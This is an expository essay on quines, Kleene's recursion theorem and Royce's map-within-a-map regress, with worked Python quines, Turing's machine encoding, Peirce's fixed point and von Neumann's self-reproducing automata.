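# Quines, Kleene's Recursion Theorem and the Map-Within-a-Map Regress

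## Programs, states and models

The map-within-a-map regress is an argument that no finite system can hold a complete model of itself. Because the model is part of the system, a complete one would have to include a model of the model, then a model of that, and so on without end. The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this with a perfect map of England that lies on English ground. Two ideas from computer science seem to be counterexamples. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, is more general. It states that for any computable task that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that does that task with its own text. The question is whether such programs show that a finite system can hold a complete model of itself.

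The answer depends on what counts as a model and which feature of the system it models. Both are easiest to specify for computing machines.

### Programs as finite texts

A program is a finite string of symbols that determines what a machine does. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described the kind of machine that most of the later theory is based on. It works on a tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many conditions and scans one square. For each condition and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol to print, which way to move and which condition to enter next.

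Turing's first example machine uses four rules to print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square after each digit. In condition 1, on a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters condition 2. In condition 2 it moves right and enters condition 3. In condition 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters condition 4. In condition 4 it moves right and returns to condition 1.

Turing then turned the table into a number. A condition becomes the letter D followed by a run of As, a symbol becomes D followed by a run of Cs, and R stands for a move to the right, so that the first rule comes out as DADDCRDAA with a semicolon to close it. Putting a digit for each letter (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, and so on) gives 3133253117. The whole machine is

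31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Anyone who knows the code can recover the four rules from these 47 digits, so the number is another way of writing the program. Logicians call such a number an index of the program. Turing also gave a second, longer number for a program that prints the same sequence, which he got by adding a rule that is never used.

### Running a text and handling it

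A program written as a string or a number can be the input to another program. A text editor can count the lines in a game's source file or replace a word in it without starting the game, because it treats the text as data. An interpreter given the same file runs it as instructions.

An interpreter, or universal program, runs any program text that it receives as data. Turing designed one whose tape begins with the rules of some machine M, followed by a double colon and a growing record of M's steps. In each round the interpreter reads M's condition and scanned symbol from the latest entry, finds the rule that begins with that pair, and writes the next entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that the interpreter treats both the program and the record of its running as letters to copy, mark, erase and compare. The interpreter's own rule table is finite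 and stays the same size however elaborate M is.

A machine does not automatically have access to its own text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, writes R for a machine and ⟨R⟩ for the string that describes it, and remarks that no Turing machine starts with its own description on its tape. A machine that works on its own description must therefore obtain it first.

Philosophers of language draw a similar distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the sentence *Jim went to Paris* uses the name to talk about a man, while *"Jim" has three letters* mentions the name to talk about the word itself. If Jim is also called James, replacing "Jim" with "James" doesn't change whether the first sentence is true, but it makes the second false. Running a program text is like using it,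 and handling it as data is like mentioning it. The analogy is rough because philosophers disagree about exactly how to draw the distinction, some quoted words are both used and mentioned, and an interpreter handles a text as data in order to run it.

### Programs that never finish

Turing intended his machines to print forever. In later accounts, a machine can usually halt, and its output is whatever is on the tape when it does. Some runs never halt. For example, a program might take a whole number n and try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n. It halts with the output 7 when given 49, but never halts when given 50, because no whole number has 50 as its square and the search has no limit. A programmer could add a limit here, but for some searches nobody knows what limit to add.

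The function this program computes has a value at 49 but not at 50. Logicians call a function partial if it is undefined at some inputs and total if it has a value at every input, although the term "partial computable function" also covers total computable functions. The notation f ≃ g means that at each input f and g either have the same value or are both undefined.

One might think that a stricter programming language could do away with all this by admitting only programs that halt. Such languages exist, but a language of that kind cannot contain its own interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) gives the reason in a few lines. Write U(e, n) for the output of program number e on input n, and suppose that U always has a value. Then so does

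d(n) = U(n, n) + 1,

the function that runs program n on its own number and adds one. If the interpreter belongs to the language, and the language can also copy an input and add one, then some program in it computes d. Let its number be j, so that d(n) = U(j, n) for every n. Now put j for n. The result is U(j, j) + 1 = U(j, j), which no number satisfies. Partial functions remove the contradiction, because program j can simply run for ever on its own number, and then neither side has a value. The primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes before entering them, show the other side of the bargain. They are all total, and the function that interprets them is computable but lies outside the class.

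The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input. No program can do this. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose some program, the decider, could solve the problem. Then we could write a program q that takes any program p, uses the decider to check whether p halts when given p itself as input, and does the opposite. Given its own text, q would halt if and only if it did not, which is a contradiction. Most textbooks credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the proof in his 1936 paper, which shows that other problems are undecidable. They trace the proof to a 1952 book by Kleene and the problem's name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, but still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

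### Text, state and behaviour

A model of a thing is something from which one can recover, by a fixed rule, how the thing is. A complete model leaves nothing out. But "a complete model of itself" is ambiguous when the thing is a machine, and a very small machine is enough to bring this out. Imagine a counter with one button and a three-digit display, running this program:

1. Set the count to 0.
2. Copy the count to the display.
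3. Wait for a press of the button.
4. Add 1 to the count, or put it back to 0 if it stands at 999.
5. Go to line 2.

The program text is those five lines. A copy of them on a card inside the case would be a complete model of the text, and it would stay accurate unless someone reprogrammed the counter.

The machine's state at any moment consists of its program, the contents of its memory and its position in the computation. For example, the count and the display may both be 041 while the current line is 3. When someone presses the button, for an instant the count is 042, the display is still 041 and the current line is 5. So the display is a slightly delayed model of one part of the state, the count. It leaves out the program and the current line. A complete record of the state has to include both, and the next press makes that record out of date.

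The changing part of a Turing machine's state is what Turing called the complete configuration, which consists of the symbols on the tape, the position of the scanned square and the machine's current condition. Textbooks often call the condition alone the "state". Turing wrote complete configurations in the same letters as the rules and gave them numbers too, so a machine can handle a description of a state just as it handles a program text. The description and the program text can differ greatly in size. The machine that prints 0101... has a program text of 47 digits, while the used part of its tape grows by a square at every move.

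A program's behaviour is what it outputs, or whether it outputs anything, on each input. After k presses the counter shows the remainder when k is divided by 1,000. This description covers every number of presses, including numbers no one will ever reach, but leaves out how the counter works. A rewritten counter that adds 2 and then takes away 1 would behave identically. So would a mechanical tally counter with three brass wheels, which has no program text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any program can be padded with redundant steps like these, so every partial computable function has infinitely many indices. Fenner uses "behaves like" in this sense, to mean that two machines both accept, both reject, both run for ever or both give the same output, even if their texts have nothing in common.

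A program's text determines its behaviour, but different texts can produce the same behaviour. The text alone does not determine the program's current state, since the counter's five lines are the same whether the count is 041 or 042. There may also be no general method for working out the behaviour from the text. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as giving an output on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide, for every program text, whether the program has it. Individual programs can still be easy to check, and a minute's reading is enough for the counter.

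### Literal and implicit descriptions

Descriptions can also be literal or implicit. A literal description has a separate part for each part of its object, so a million zeros written out take a million characters. The phrase "a million zeros" specifies the same string in fifteen characters, including spaces, but it is implicit because someone or something has to unpack it. Unpacking the zeros is trivial. A short program for the digits of pi also specifies every digit, but finding the billionth takes a good deal of computing.

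Quotation is a literal way of describing a text. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a quotation contains the expression it quotes. The two quotation marks always make the quotation slightly longer than that expression.

The same string can describe one thing literally and another implicitly. Turing's 47 digits spell out four rules in order, so they describe the program text literally. They also determine an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, but describe it only implicitly, since a machine must carry out the rules to produce it. Behaviour generally needs an implicit description. For example, a literal description of the counter's behaviour would be an infinite table with a row for each number of presses.

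An implicit description is complete only relative to a way of unpacking it. A reader needs English to unpack "a million zeros" and Turing's code to unpack the 47 digits. The choice of code has little effect on length, since one can always put a translator in front of the old description, and the translator adds the same number of digits for every object. But no code can shorten every string, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to describe them. In any code, at least one string of each length therefore has no shorter description, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a description shorter by eleven digits or more. The count in the little counter is easy to describe, but if a machine's memory holds the results of a thousand coin tosses, a complete description of its state will almost certainly be about as long as the list of tosses.

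## The regress argument: a map that must contain itself

### Royce's map of England

In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), Royce asked what would happen if someone tried to draw a perfect map of England on English ground. The essay is a long supplement to the first volume of *The World and the Individual*, which defends absolute idealism, the view that everything real belongs to one all-inclusive experience, the Absolute. As Peters explains in *Resemblance made absolutely exact* (2008), Royce invented the map for a technical dispute with another absolute idealist, F. H. Bradley. Bradley held that any attempt to explain how one thing can have many parts produces an endless series of relations, because two parts need a relation to join them, that relation needs further relations to join it to the parts, and so on. He took the endlessness as a sign that the explanation had failed.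 Royce wanted an example in which an endless series follows from one clear instruction.

In Royce's story, someone levels and smooths a patch of England and draws a perfect map of the country there. The map can use any scale or projection, but every detail of the country's surface, natural or artificial, must have its own corresponding detail on the map. The map is itself one of those details, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a smaller one again, "and so on without limit". An observer with perfect eyesight who found a last map, with no further England inside it, would know that the map-maker had failed. An ordinary map laid out in an English field avoids this regress because it shows the country only roughly.

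Royce granted that people could never make such a map and that it would need infinitely divisible space, but he did not conclude that it was impossible. Suppose, he wrote, that a revelation assured us that a perfect map of England exists somewhere in England, no matter who made it or how. Then infinitely many maps would exist there at once, without anyone having to draw them one after another. Bradley would have rejected the revelation as a contradiction. Royce replied that believers and doubters alike must see that the single plan of mapping England perfectly within England implies the infinite series of maps.

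### Dedekind's definition and Royce's Absolute

Royce took his mathematics from the German mathematician Richard Dedekind. We usually call a collection infinite if counting it would never end. Dedekind called a collection infinite if its members match one-to-one with the members of a proper part of it, meaning a part that leaves something out. The whole numbers pass this test, since we can match each number n with 2n, and the even numbers leave out all the odd ones. Royce wrote out the result of repeating the rule:

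1, 2, 3, 4, 5, ...

2, 4, 6, 8, 10, ...

4, 8, 12, 16, 20, ...

8, 16, 24, 32, 40, ...

Each row is to the row above it as the map is to England. The same doubling rule produces every later row. The image of 3 is 6, and because 6 is also a whole number, it has an image too, 12. A finite collection can't be paired one-to-one with only part of itself. The numbers from 1 to 10 include only five even numbers, so five of the ten would have no partner.

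Royce also followed Dedekind in using self-mapping to explain where counting comes from. Suppose a collection matches one-to-one with everything in it except a single element, which we call One. The image of One is called Two, the image of Two is called Three, and so on. This single rule puts the elements in order without any prior counting.

Dedekind used his own realm of thoughts to prove that infinite collections exist. For any thought, there is a further thought that the first can be an object of his thinking. Different thoughts have different further thoughts, and at least one thing he can think of, his own ego, is not one of these further thoughts. So his realm of thoughts can be matched one-to-one with a proper part of itself. Mathematicians no longer rely on this proof, and standard set theory assumes that an infinite collection exists. But Royce saw in the proof the structure of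 an ideal self. Someone completely aware of thinking that today is Tuesday would also be aware that this is one of their thoughts, that this reflection is another thought, and so on without end. Royce conceded that no human mind is like this from one instant to the next.

Royce believed that the Absolute represents itself. As an idealist, he held that nothing is real unless it is experienced. If something is experienced, the fact that it is experienced is a second fact, which must be experienced too. The Absolute therefore contains an endless series of facts about its own experience, all present at once. Royce used the same argument against Bradley, whose Absolute stands above all relations. If that is a fact, Bradley's Absolute must experience it, and so it represents itself.

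Royce was right that an endless structure need not be contradictory, as the doubled numbers show. His argument about the Absolute is much weaker, because it depends on idealism and on the assumption that being aware of an experience always takes a second, separate experience. Royce noted that Spinoza had given both answers to a similar question, whether having an adequate idea already involves having an idea of that idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviewers admired the book's philosophical skill but objected to its conclusions, and the logician Charles Sanders Peirce sharply criticised its use of logic.

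### The argument in reverse

Royce reasoned from a perfect map to an infinite England. If we are sure that a system is finite, we can run his reasoning backwards and conclude that it contains no perfect map. That gives the regress argument:

1. A complete model of a system represents every part of the system.
2. The model is itself a part of the system, but not the whole of it.
3. Each part of the system has its own separate part of the model to represent it.
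4. So the model contains a model of itself, which contains a model of that model, and so on without end.
5. A finite system has no room for endlessly many models, each one a proper part of the last.

Therefore no finite system contains a complete model of itself.

With premise 3, the conclusion has a short proof that doesn't use maps within maps. Suppose the system has n parts and m of them make up the model. By premise 2, m is smaller than n. By premises 1 and 3, the n parts need n separate representatives, all inside the model, so m is at least n. This contradicts premise 2.

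We can trace the nesting by following one part of England. Let f(x) be the part of the map that represents x, and let x be York Minster, which stands away from the map. Then f(x) is the Minster's mark on the map, f(f(x)) is the mark that represents that mark, and so on. No two items in this series can be the same. Suppose, for example, that applying f three times gave the same result as applying it seven times. Since f never gives two different things the same representative, we could remove three applications from each side, and the Minster would be the result of applying f four times. But that result lies on the map, and the Minster doesn't. So the series never repeats, and England must have infinitely many parts, as Royce said.

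The second half of premise 2 is needed because a finite system can represent itself exactly if the whole system does the representing. In Royce's example of four things, b stands for a, c for b, d for c and a for d, so every part has its own representative and no regress begins. Crystals have symmetries of this kind, because some rotations carry a crystal's form exactly onto itself. But such a scheme is no use as a map, because it takes up the whole country and makes each place stand for a different one.

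The argument also has versions about things that reproduce, whose plans would apparently have to contain plans of themselves. The computer scientist John Case has discussed another version, about machines that hold their own descriptions. In every version, premise 3 is the one to question, because premise 1 only defines "complete", premise 2 describes the situation, and the remaining steps follow. Premise 3 requires the model to be a literal description. Royce's definition of a perfect map includes this requirement, so the premise holds for his map. But an implicit description can also be a complete model. For example, a drawing of a fence with 10,000 identical posts can show one post and state the number and the spacing, and a builder who follows it will get every post right.

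### Where the maps run out

Suppose that England is 600 km long and that the map's scale is 1:1000. Each map is then a thousand times shorter than the one that contains it:

| Map | Length | About as long as |
|---|---|---|
| First | 600 m | six football pitches end to end |
| Second | 60 cm | a small poster |
| Third | 0.6 mm | a coarse grain of sand |
| Fourth | 0.6 micrometres | a small bacterium |
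| Fifth | 0.6 nanometres | two or three atoms in a row |

The fifth map is too small to show a coastline, let alone a sixth map. A larger scale only delays the problem. At 1:10 the fifteenth map is 0.6 nanometres long, and at 1:2 the fiftieth is about that length.

Strictly, though, even the first map fails. It is a thousand times smaller than the country in each direction, so it covers only a millionth of the area. If England's surface consists of atoms, each atom on the map's surface would have to represent about a million of the country's atoms, but premise 3 allows it to represent only one. A draughtsman who ignored anything smaller than a pebble might not notice a problem until the third or fourth map.

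The "room" in premise 5 must therefore mean a supply of distinct parts, not area, since every later map lies inside the first and takes up no extra ground. If space were infinitely divisible and the surface could carry arbitrarily small marks, the endless series would fit inside those 600 metres.

### The point that all the maps share

Royce remarked that the nested maps would cluster around a limiting point whose exact position one could work out. The calculation is easy along a single line. Measure distances in kilometres northwards from the southern end of England, and lay the map with its own southern end at 300, facing the same way as the country. A place at distance x then has its mark at

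f(x) = 300 + x/1000.

The southern end of the country, where x = 0, is marked at 300. The mark of that mark is at 300.3, and the next is at 300.3003. The sequence converges to p = 300,000/999, the solution of p = 300 + p/1000. This is a fixed point, a place that coincides with its own mark. It lies about 300 metres north of the map's southern edge and within every map in the series. It is the only fixed point, because the marks of any two points are a thousand times closer together than the points themselves, whereas two fixed points would be exactly as far apart as their marks.

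Even an ordinary road map of England, laid flat on the ground anywhere in England, has one point that lies exactly over the place it represents. Turning the map moves the point but doesn't get rid of it. The "you are here" arrow on a town's street plan marks the same kind of point. The point exists whether or not anyone marks it. In a passage in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994) about an island's map lying on the island's soil, Peirce described the point as "marked or not".

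Peirce made more of the point in a 1903 lecture, printed as *Degenerate Thirdness*, where he imagined an infinitely detailed map lying on the soil of its own country. Each map in the nested series appears in the next as a map of the country, so he described each as representing the country to the next. The point common to all the maps represents only itself, and only to itself. Peirce called it "the precise analogue of pure self-consciousness", by which he meant an awareness with no content beyond itself. He told his audience that they might have heard something like this from Royce, but that the idea was neither Royce's nor his own, and that he had used it in this connection thirty years earlier.

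Peirce allowed the map to distort the country's provinces to any extent, provided that it kept their boundaries and neighbours right. That condition is too weak to guarantee a single fixed point. For a country with a single boundary line, a later theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees at least one, but there may be more. For example, a map-maker could draw one village at full size, exactly where it stands, and squeeze the rest of the country in around it. The whole village would then belong to every map. To get a single point, Peirce needed the maps to shrink towards nothing, as they do at any ordinary scale.

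The point has some merit as an image of self-consciousness, because it represents itself without needing a second representation. But it represents very little, so nobody could learn from it where York is or what the rest of the map looks like. Peirce accepted this, and described the point as self-sufficient but not a complete representation. The fixed point therefore does not weaken the regress argument, because a complete model would have to be a part that represents the whole, not just itself.

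### Russell, Borges and Popper

Bertrand Russell used Royce's map in his 1919 *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* to illustrate an infinite collection that matches a part of itself. The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges said he found the map in one of Russell's books around 1921, and Peters infers that it was this one. Borges described the map in a 1939 essay on fictions within fictions, and again in a 1949 essay on *Don Quixote*, some of whose characters have read *Don Quixote*. He presented the 1949 passage as a quotation from Royce, but it is a much compressed translation. Royce thought the map revealed the structure of the universe, whereas Peters reads Borges as using such figures to show how attempts at perfect duplication go wrong.

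The philosopher Karl Popper gave a version of the problem using a room in a 1982 book against determinism. A man draws a plan of the room he is in and wants it to include the plan itself. Every line he adds is one more thing in the room that he hasn't drawn yet, so he never finishes. Popper used this as a simple illustration of why we can never have complete knowledge of a universe that contains that knowledge. He also argued for the separate claim that no machine can fully predict its own future.

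The man in the room keeps changing what he has to draw by drawing it, a problem that a finished map of England doesn't have. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, calls this kind of effect interference, and argues that any system that acts within the domain it represents will encounter it. But interference wouldn't stop someone from producing the plan in one go. Suppose the room is 6 metres long, the scale is 1:20, and the man leaves out any mark smaller than a millimetre. The plan is 30 cm long, the plan within it is 1.5 cm, and the next would be 0.75 mm, so he can omit it. He could work out the design in another room, print it and put it in its place, where it would be correct to the standard he had set. An exact plan would still be impossible, however quickly he produced it, because the sheet has fewer parts than the room.

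### A coarse map and a label

The rounded-off plan is one of two easy ways to escape the regress. Suppose the map of England must show everything at least a metre across. The 600-metre map then has to show itself, as a patch 60 cm long. A county 100 km wide takes up 100 metres of the map, so the patch has to show that county too, 10 cm wide. But the patch is less than a metre long, so the map doesn't have to include a picture of it, and the series stops. Royce described a still coarser kind of map, in which one mark stands for many things, and pointed out that the maps we actually make don't need to contain a visible picture of themselves. He counted this omission as a failure to carry out the original purpose.

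The coarse map violates premise 1, since it no longer represents every part of the country. This usually doesn't matter to a traveller, because few journeys depend on the details of a small patch of paper. Leaving out details would often ruin a program text, however, because a program that lacks a single symbol may do something quite different or fail to run at all.

The other way out is to write "this map" on the spot where the map lies. The map-maker can then leave that spot otherwise blank and draw the rest of England in as much detail as the paper allows. No information need be lost, because a reader who wants to know what that spot looks like can look at the sheet covering it. The mark for York represents the city and, through the label, also shows the reader what the mark itself looks like. The map-maker therefore gives up premise 3 without making the map any coarser.

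But the words "this map" only point to the map without describing it, and they work only for a reader who has the sheet and knows what "this" refers to. The label would be the same on a map full of mistakes. If someone cut out the label and posted it to Paris, the recipient would learn nothing about the map. If someone took the whole sheet to Paris, "this map" would still refer to the sheet, but the label would mark the place in England where the sheet used to be. A program that has to work on its own text is like the person who receives only the label, because the words "this program" give it no text to count, copy or compare.

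## Quines: a finite text that prints itself

The obvious way to make a program print its own text is to put that text in quotation marks after a print command. In the programming language Python, `print('hello')` displays the word between the quotation marks. The program has 14 characters and its output has 5. To print those 14 characters, we can quote them in turn:

```
print("print('hello')")
```

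This program has 23 characters and prints 14. A program of the same kind that printed all 23 would need at least 32, because the word "print", two brackets and two quotation marks always add nine. *Self Aware Programs* works through a similar series of attempts and notes that each program is longer than the text it prints. A program of this kind that printed itself would have to be at least nine characters longer than itself, which is impossible for a finite text. The quotation is part of the program, so it would have to contain a quotation of itself, just as Royce's map has to contain a map of itself.

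In GW-BASIC, an old language for home computers, the one-line program `10 LIST` displays its own text because LIST tells the interpreter to show the program it has loaded. In other languages, a program can open its own source file and print the contents. Programmers regard both as cheating, and Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* requires a quine to compute its text instead. The LIST command is like the label "this map", which is informative only to someone who has the sheet. Esolang's *Quine* repeats the American writer Douglas Hofstadter's point that a sheet of paper isn't a quine just because a photocopier can copy it. Most programmers also exclude the empty file, which some languages accept as a program that prints nothing. An entry of that kind won a prize for "worst abuse of the rules" in a 1994 programming contest.

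### A quine in 31 characters

This Python program prints itself without any of these tricks:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program has 31 characters and two commands. The command `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'` stores the 16 characters between the quotation marks under the name s. Then `print(s%s)` prints the result of `s%s`. When a percent sign stands between two texts, Python treats the left one as a template and inserts the right one at the template's placeholder. Here s is on both sides, so Python fills in the template with a copy of the template.

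Two items in the template have special meanings. The placeholder `%r` tells Python to insert the text with quotation marks around it. The pair `%%` produces one ordinary percent sign, since a single percent sign would start a placeholder. Python copies everything else unchanged. Going through the stored string from left to right gives:

| Stored characters | Printed characters | Number stored | Number printed |
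|---|---|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` | 2 | 2 |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` | 2 | 18 |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` | 8 | 8 |
| `%%` | `%` | 2 | 1 |
| `s)` | `s)` | 2 | 2 |
| | **Total** | 16 | 31 |

The printed pieces, joined together, are the program. (Python's print command also ends its output with a line break, so for an exact match the file must end with one too.)

The regress stops at `%r`, a placeholder that takes up two characters however long the stored string is. Python replaces it with the string and its quotation marks, 18 characters in all. Those characters could not be spelled out inside the string, which has only 16, but they don't need to be, because the string is already in memory and Python copies it from there.

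The inserted copy also contains the placeholder `%r`, but Python leaves it as it is and continues with the rest of the template. If Python also filled in placeholders in the text it inserted, each insertion would add a new one, and the program would never finish.

*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) makes the same point in general terms: a quine has no room to quote its whole text, so it has to store a compressed version and expand it. The compression in this case is slight, because the stored string leaves out only its own quotation, which Python can supply. The string is therefore an implicit description of the program.

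### Quine's sentence

The word "quine" comes from Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He named these programs after the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had devised a sentence that refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". It has only fourteen words:

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

If the seven words in quotation marks are preceded by their own quotation, the result is the sentence itself. So the sentence asserts its own falsehood, which makes it true if and only if it is false.

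The trouble comes from the word "falsehood" and not from the way the sentence refers to itself. This one has the same construction:

"Is eighteen words long when preceded by its quotation" is eighteen words long when preceded by its quotation.

It also describes itself, and it is true. Each sentence repeats its words, mentioning them inside the quotation marks and using them outside. Hofstadter described a self-printing program in similar terms: "one string functions in two ways: first as program, and second as data".

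People wrote quines before the programs had that name. Hamish Dewar, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, wrote one in the 1960s in the language Atlas Autocode.

### The two-part recipe

The Python quine relies on Python's templates, but the method works in any general-purpose language that can print its own symbols. Finlayson (2025), in *The Recursion Theorem*, explains it for Turing machines. For any text w, it is easy to produce a program that writes w and stops. Write q(w) for the text of that program. The recipe then has three steps:

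1. Write a working part, W. When W finds a text t on the tape, it works out q(t) and writes it in front of t.
2. Apply q to the text of W. The result, q(W), is a storing part, a program that writes the text of W on the tape.
3. Join the two, so that the storing part runs first and W runs after it.

When the combined program runs, the storing part writes the text of W on the tape. W then reads this text and computes q(W), which is the text of the storing part. It writes q(W) in front of the text of W, so the tape now holds the text of the whole program.

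Finlayson has W work out the storing part's text from what that part has left on the tape. W's rules don't mention any particular text, so we can finish W first and then write the storing part, which quotes it. If the two parts quoted each other, each would have to be longer than the other. In the Python quine, the command that stores `s` is the storing part and `print(s%s)` is the working part. The stored string also includes the frame `s=%r`, which shows where the quotation belongs.

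Once the working part has assembled the program's text, it can do other things with it besides printing it. In Python, `len` counts the characters in a text. Adding it to the quine gives

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

This program prints 41, which is its own length. To make it, we change the working part and then make the same change in the stored string. Fenner sets an exercise in which a program has to recognise its own text. A short solution is

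```
s='s=%r;print(input()==s%%s)';print(input()==s%s)
```

This program reads a line typed by the user and prints "True" if the line is exactly the program's own 49 characters and "False" otherwise. In both examples, `s%s` produces the self-copy, which is the copy of the program's own text in memory, and the rest of the working part carries out the task on that copy. Kleene's recursion theorem states the general fact that we could replace this task with any other computation on a text.

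### How much longer the program becomes

Rosetta Code describes the usual quine as two identical parts, one plain and one quoted, which makes it about twice as long as its working code. In the 31-character quine, 13 characters lie outside the quotation marks. The stored string repeats those 13 and adds two for the placeholder and one for the doubled percent sign. The two quotation marks bring the total to 31. Adding `len` and its brackets lengthened the quine by ten characters, five in the plain part and five in the stored part.

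We can avoid the repetition by storing the working part once and running the stored text. Python's `exec` command runs a text as a program, which allows this quine:

```
s='print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)
```

The 23 characters between the single quotation marks are the working part, and no second copy of them appears elsewhere. When `exec` runs them, they print a template filled in with the string s. The string therefore serves as both program and data. This quine has 35 characters, four more than the other one, but a new task now has to appear only once:

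| Task | Stored beside a running copy | Stored once and executed |
|---|---|---|
| Print the text | 31 characters | 35 characters |
| Print its length | 41 characters | 40 characters |
| A task that needs 1,000 extra characters | 2,031 characters | 1,035 characters |

The last row assumes that the extra text contains no quotation marks, backslashes or percent signs, which can take additional characters to store.

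Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that self-referential systems grow twice as fast because every new function has to appear in both the running code and its description. This is true of the 31-character quine, but the version with `exec` shows that it isn't true of every program that can produce its own text.

The version with `exec` depends on an interpreter that Python supplies. In a language without such a command, the programmer would have to write an interpreter and include it in the program, both as running code and as stored text. That might add thousands of characters, but the number would not grow with the length of the task.

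### Organisms inside organisms

Biology had a regress of this kind long before computing. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many naturalists believed that an egg or a sperm contained a fully formed miniature of the future organism. Under this view, called preformationism, the miniature must have eggs or sperm of its own, which contain smaller miniatures, and so on for every later generation. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche accepted this and appealed to the infinite divisibility of matter, as Royce later did for his map.

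With finite matter, the miniatures soon become impossibly small. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across, roughly 1/17,000 of an adult's height. If a miniature woman of the same proportions filled the egg, her own eggs would be about 6 nanometres across, and the eggs of the miniatures inside those would be smaller than an atom. Someone who believed in only finitely many generations would not need an endless series, but would still need more than three.

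The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a version of the problem for machines in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Yet it seems that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the equipment to read and follow that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation of machines simpler than the last.

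Von Neumann later worked out sizes for machines on a flat grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. These appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. A description lists the state of every cell in a rectangle that holds the machine, along with the rectangle's size and position, with commas between the entries. For a rectangle of n cells, the description takes up at least 2n + 12 cells. A machine in a rectangle of 100 cells would need a description of at least 212 cells, which could not fit inside the rectangle.

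### Constructor, copier, controller and description

Von Neumann's solution combines three machines with a description. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. In the 1948 lecture, it floats in a reservoir of loose parts and picks out the ones it needs. The copier duplicates any description without carrying it out. The controller runs the other two in turn, attaches the copied description to the new machine, and releases the result.

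Suppose we give the constructor, copier and controller a description of all three. The constructor reads it and builds another of each machine. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machines. The offspring has everything its parent had, including the description, so it can reproduce in the same way.

The description covers the three machines but not itself. The copier gives the offspring its description, and would copy a description of any other machine just as well. Von Neumann considered this copying the essential step. If the three machines fill a rectangle of n cells and the description takes up 2n + 12 cells, parent and offspring each occupy 3n + 12. If the description also had to list its own cells, its length L would have to equal 2(n + L) + 12, which is impossible because that is always greater than L, just as no text can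 be nine characters longer than itself.

Von Neumann denied that the scheme was circular. The constructor, copier and controller work with any description, so an engineer can finish all three before writing a description of them. Attaching the description afterwards doesn't change them. Finlayson's recipe also completes the working part first.

Positioning the offspring involves a smaller circularity. The description has to state how far away to build the new machine, and that distance has to be great enough to keep the new machine and its description clear of the old ones. But a larger distance takes more digits to write, which makes the description longer. Von Neumann pointed out that as the distance increases, it soon exceeds the space needed for the longer description. Going from 1,000 cells to 1,000,000 adds only three digits in ordinary decimal notation.

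The copier works from a description because a description doesn't change while the copier examines it. To copy the machine itself, the copier would have to send signals into each cell and see how the cell responded. In a working machine, those signals might set off other parts and alter the original before the copy was complete. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine able to copy any other machine without a description would lead to logical contradictions, but he didn't prove this.

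The number of copies matters too. In a version from von Neumann's 1949 lectures, the copier uses up the original description in making two copies. The constructor uses up one of these, and the offspring takes the other. The parent then has no description left, so it can't reproduce again. Burks noted that making three copies solves this, because the parent can keep one.

Zhang and colleagues match these components to the parts of a Python quine. The stored string corresponds to the description, and the placeholder `%r` to the copier. The match with the constructor is looser because Python's template operation both unpacks the string and inserts the copy. The quine also prints only text, which someone must then run, whereas von Neumann's machine builds another working machine.

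### Changes that offspring inherit

Von Neumann also considered what happens when one element changes at random. A change in the constructor, copier or controller usually prevents the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the description leaves the parent working but gives it different offspring. If the changed part of the description specifies the constructor, copier or controller, the offspring may be sterile.

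The description can also specify an extra machine that plays no part in reproduction, much as a quine can perform an extra task. If the part of the description that specifies this machine changes, the offspring have a different extra machine and pass the change on.

The Python quine behaves in a similar way. Suppose a typing error puts a space into the working part:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s %s)
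```

Python ignores the space, and the program prints the original quine without it. Now suppose that the space is in the stored string instead:

```
s='s=%r; print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

This program prints a text with the space in both places, and that text is itself a quine. So a harmless change in the working part disappears after one generation, while the same change in the stored string persists. If we change "print" to "prink" in the stored string, the program still runs once, but the program it prints fails.

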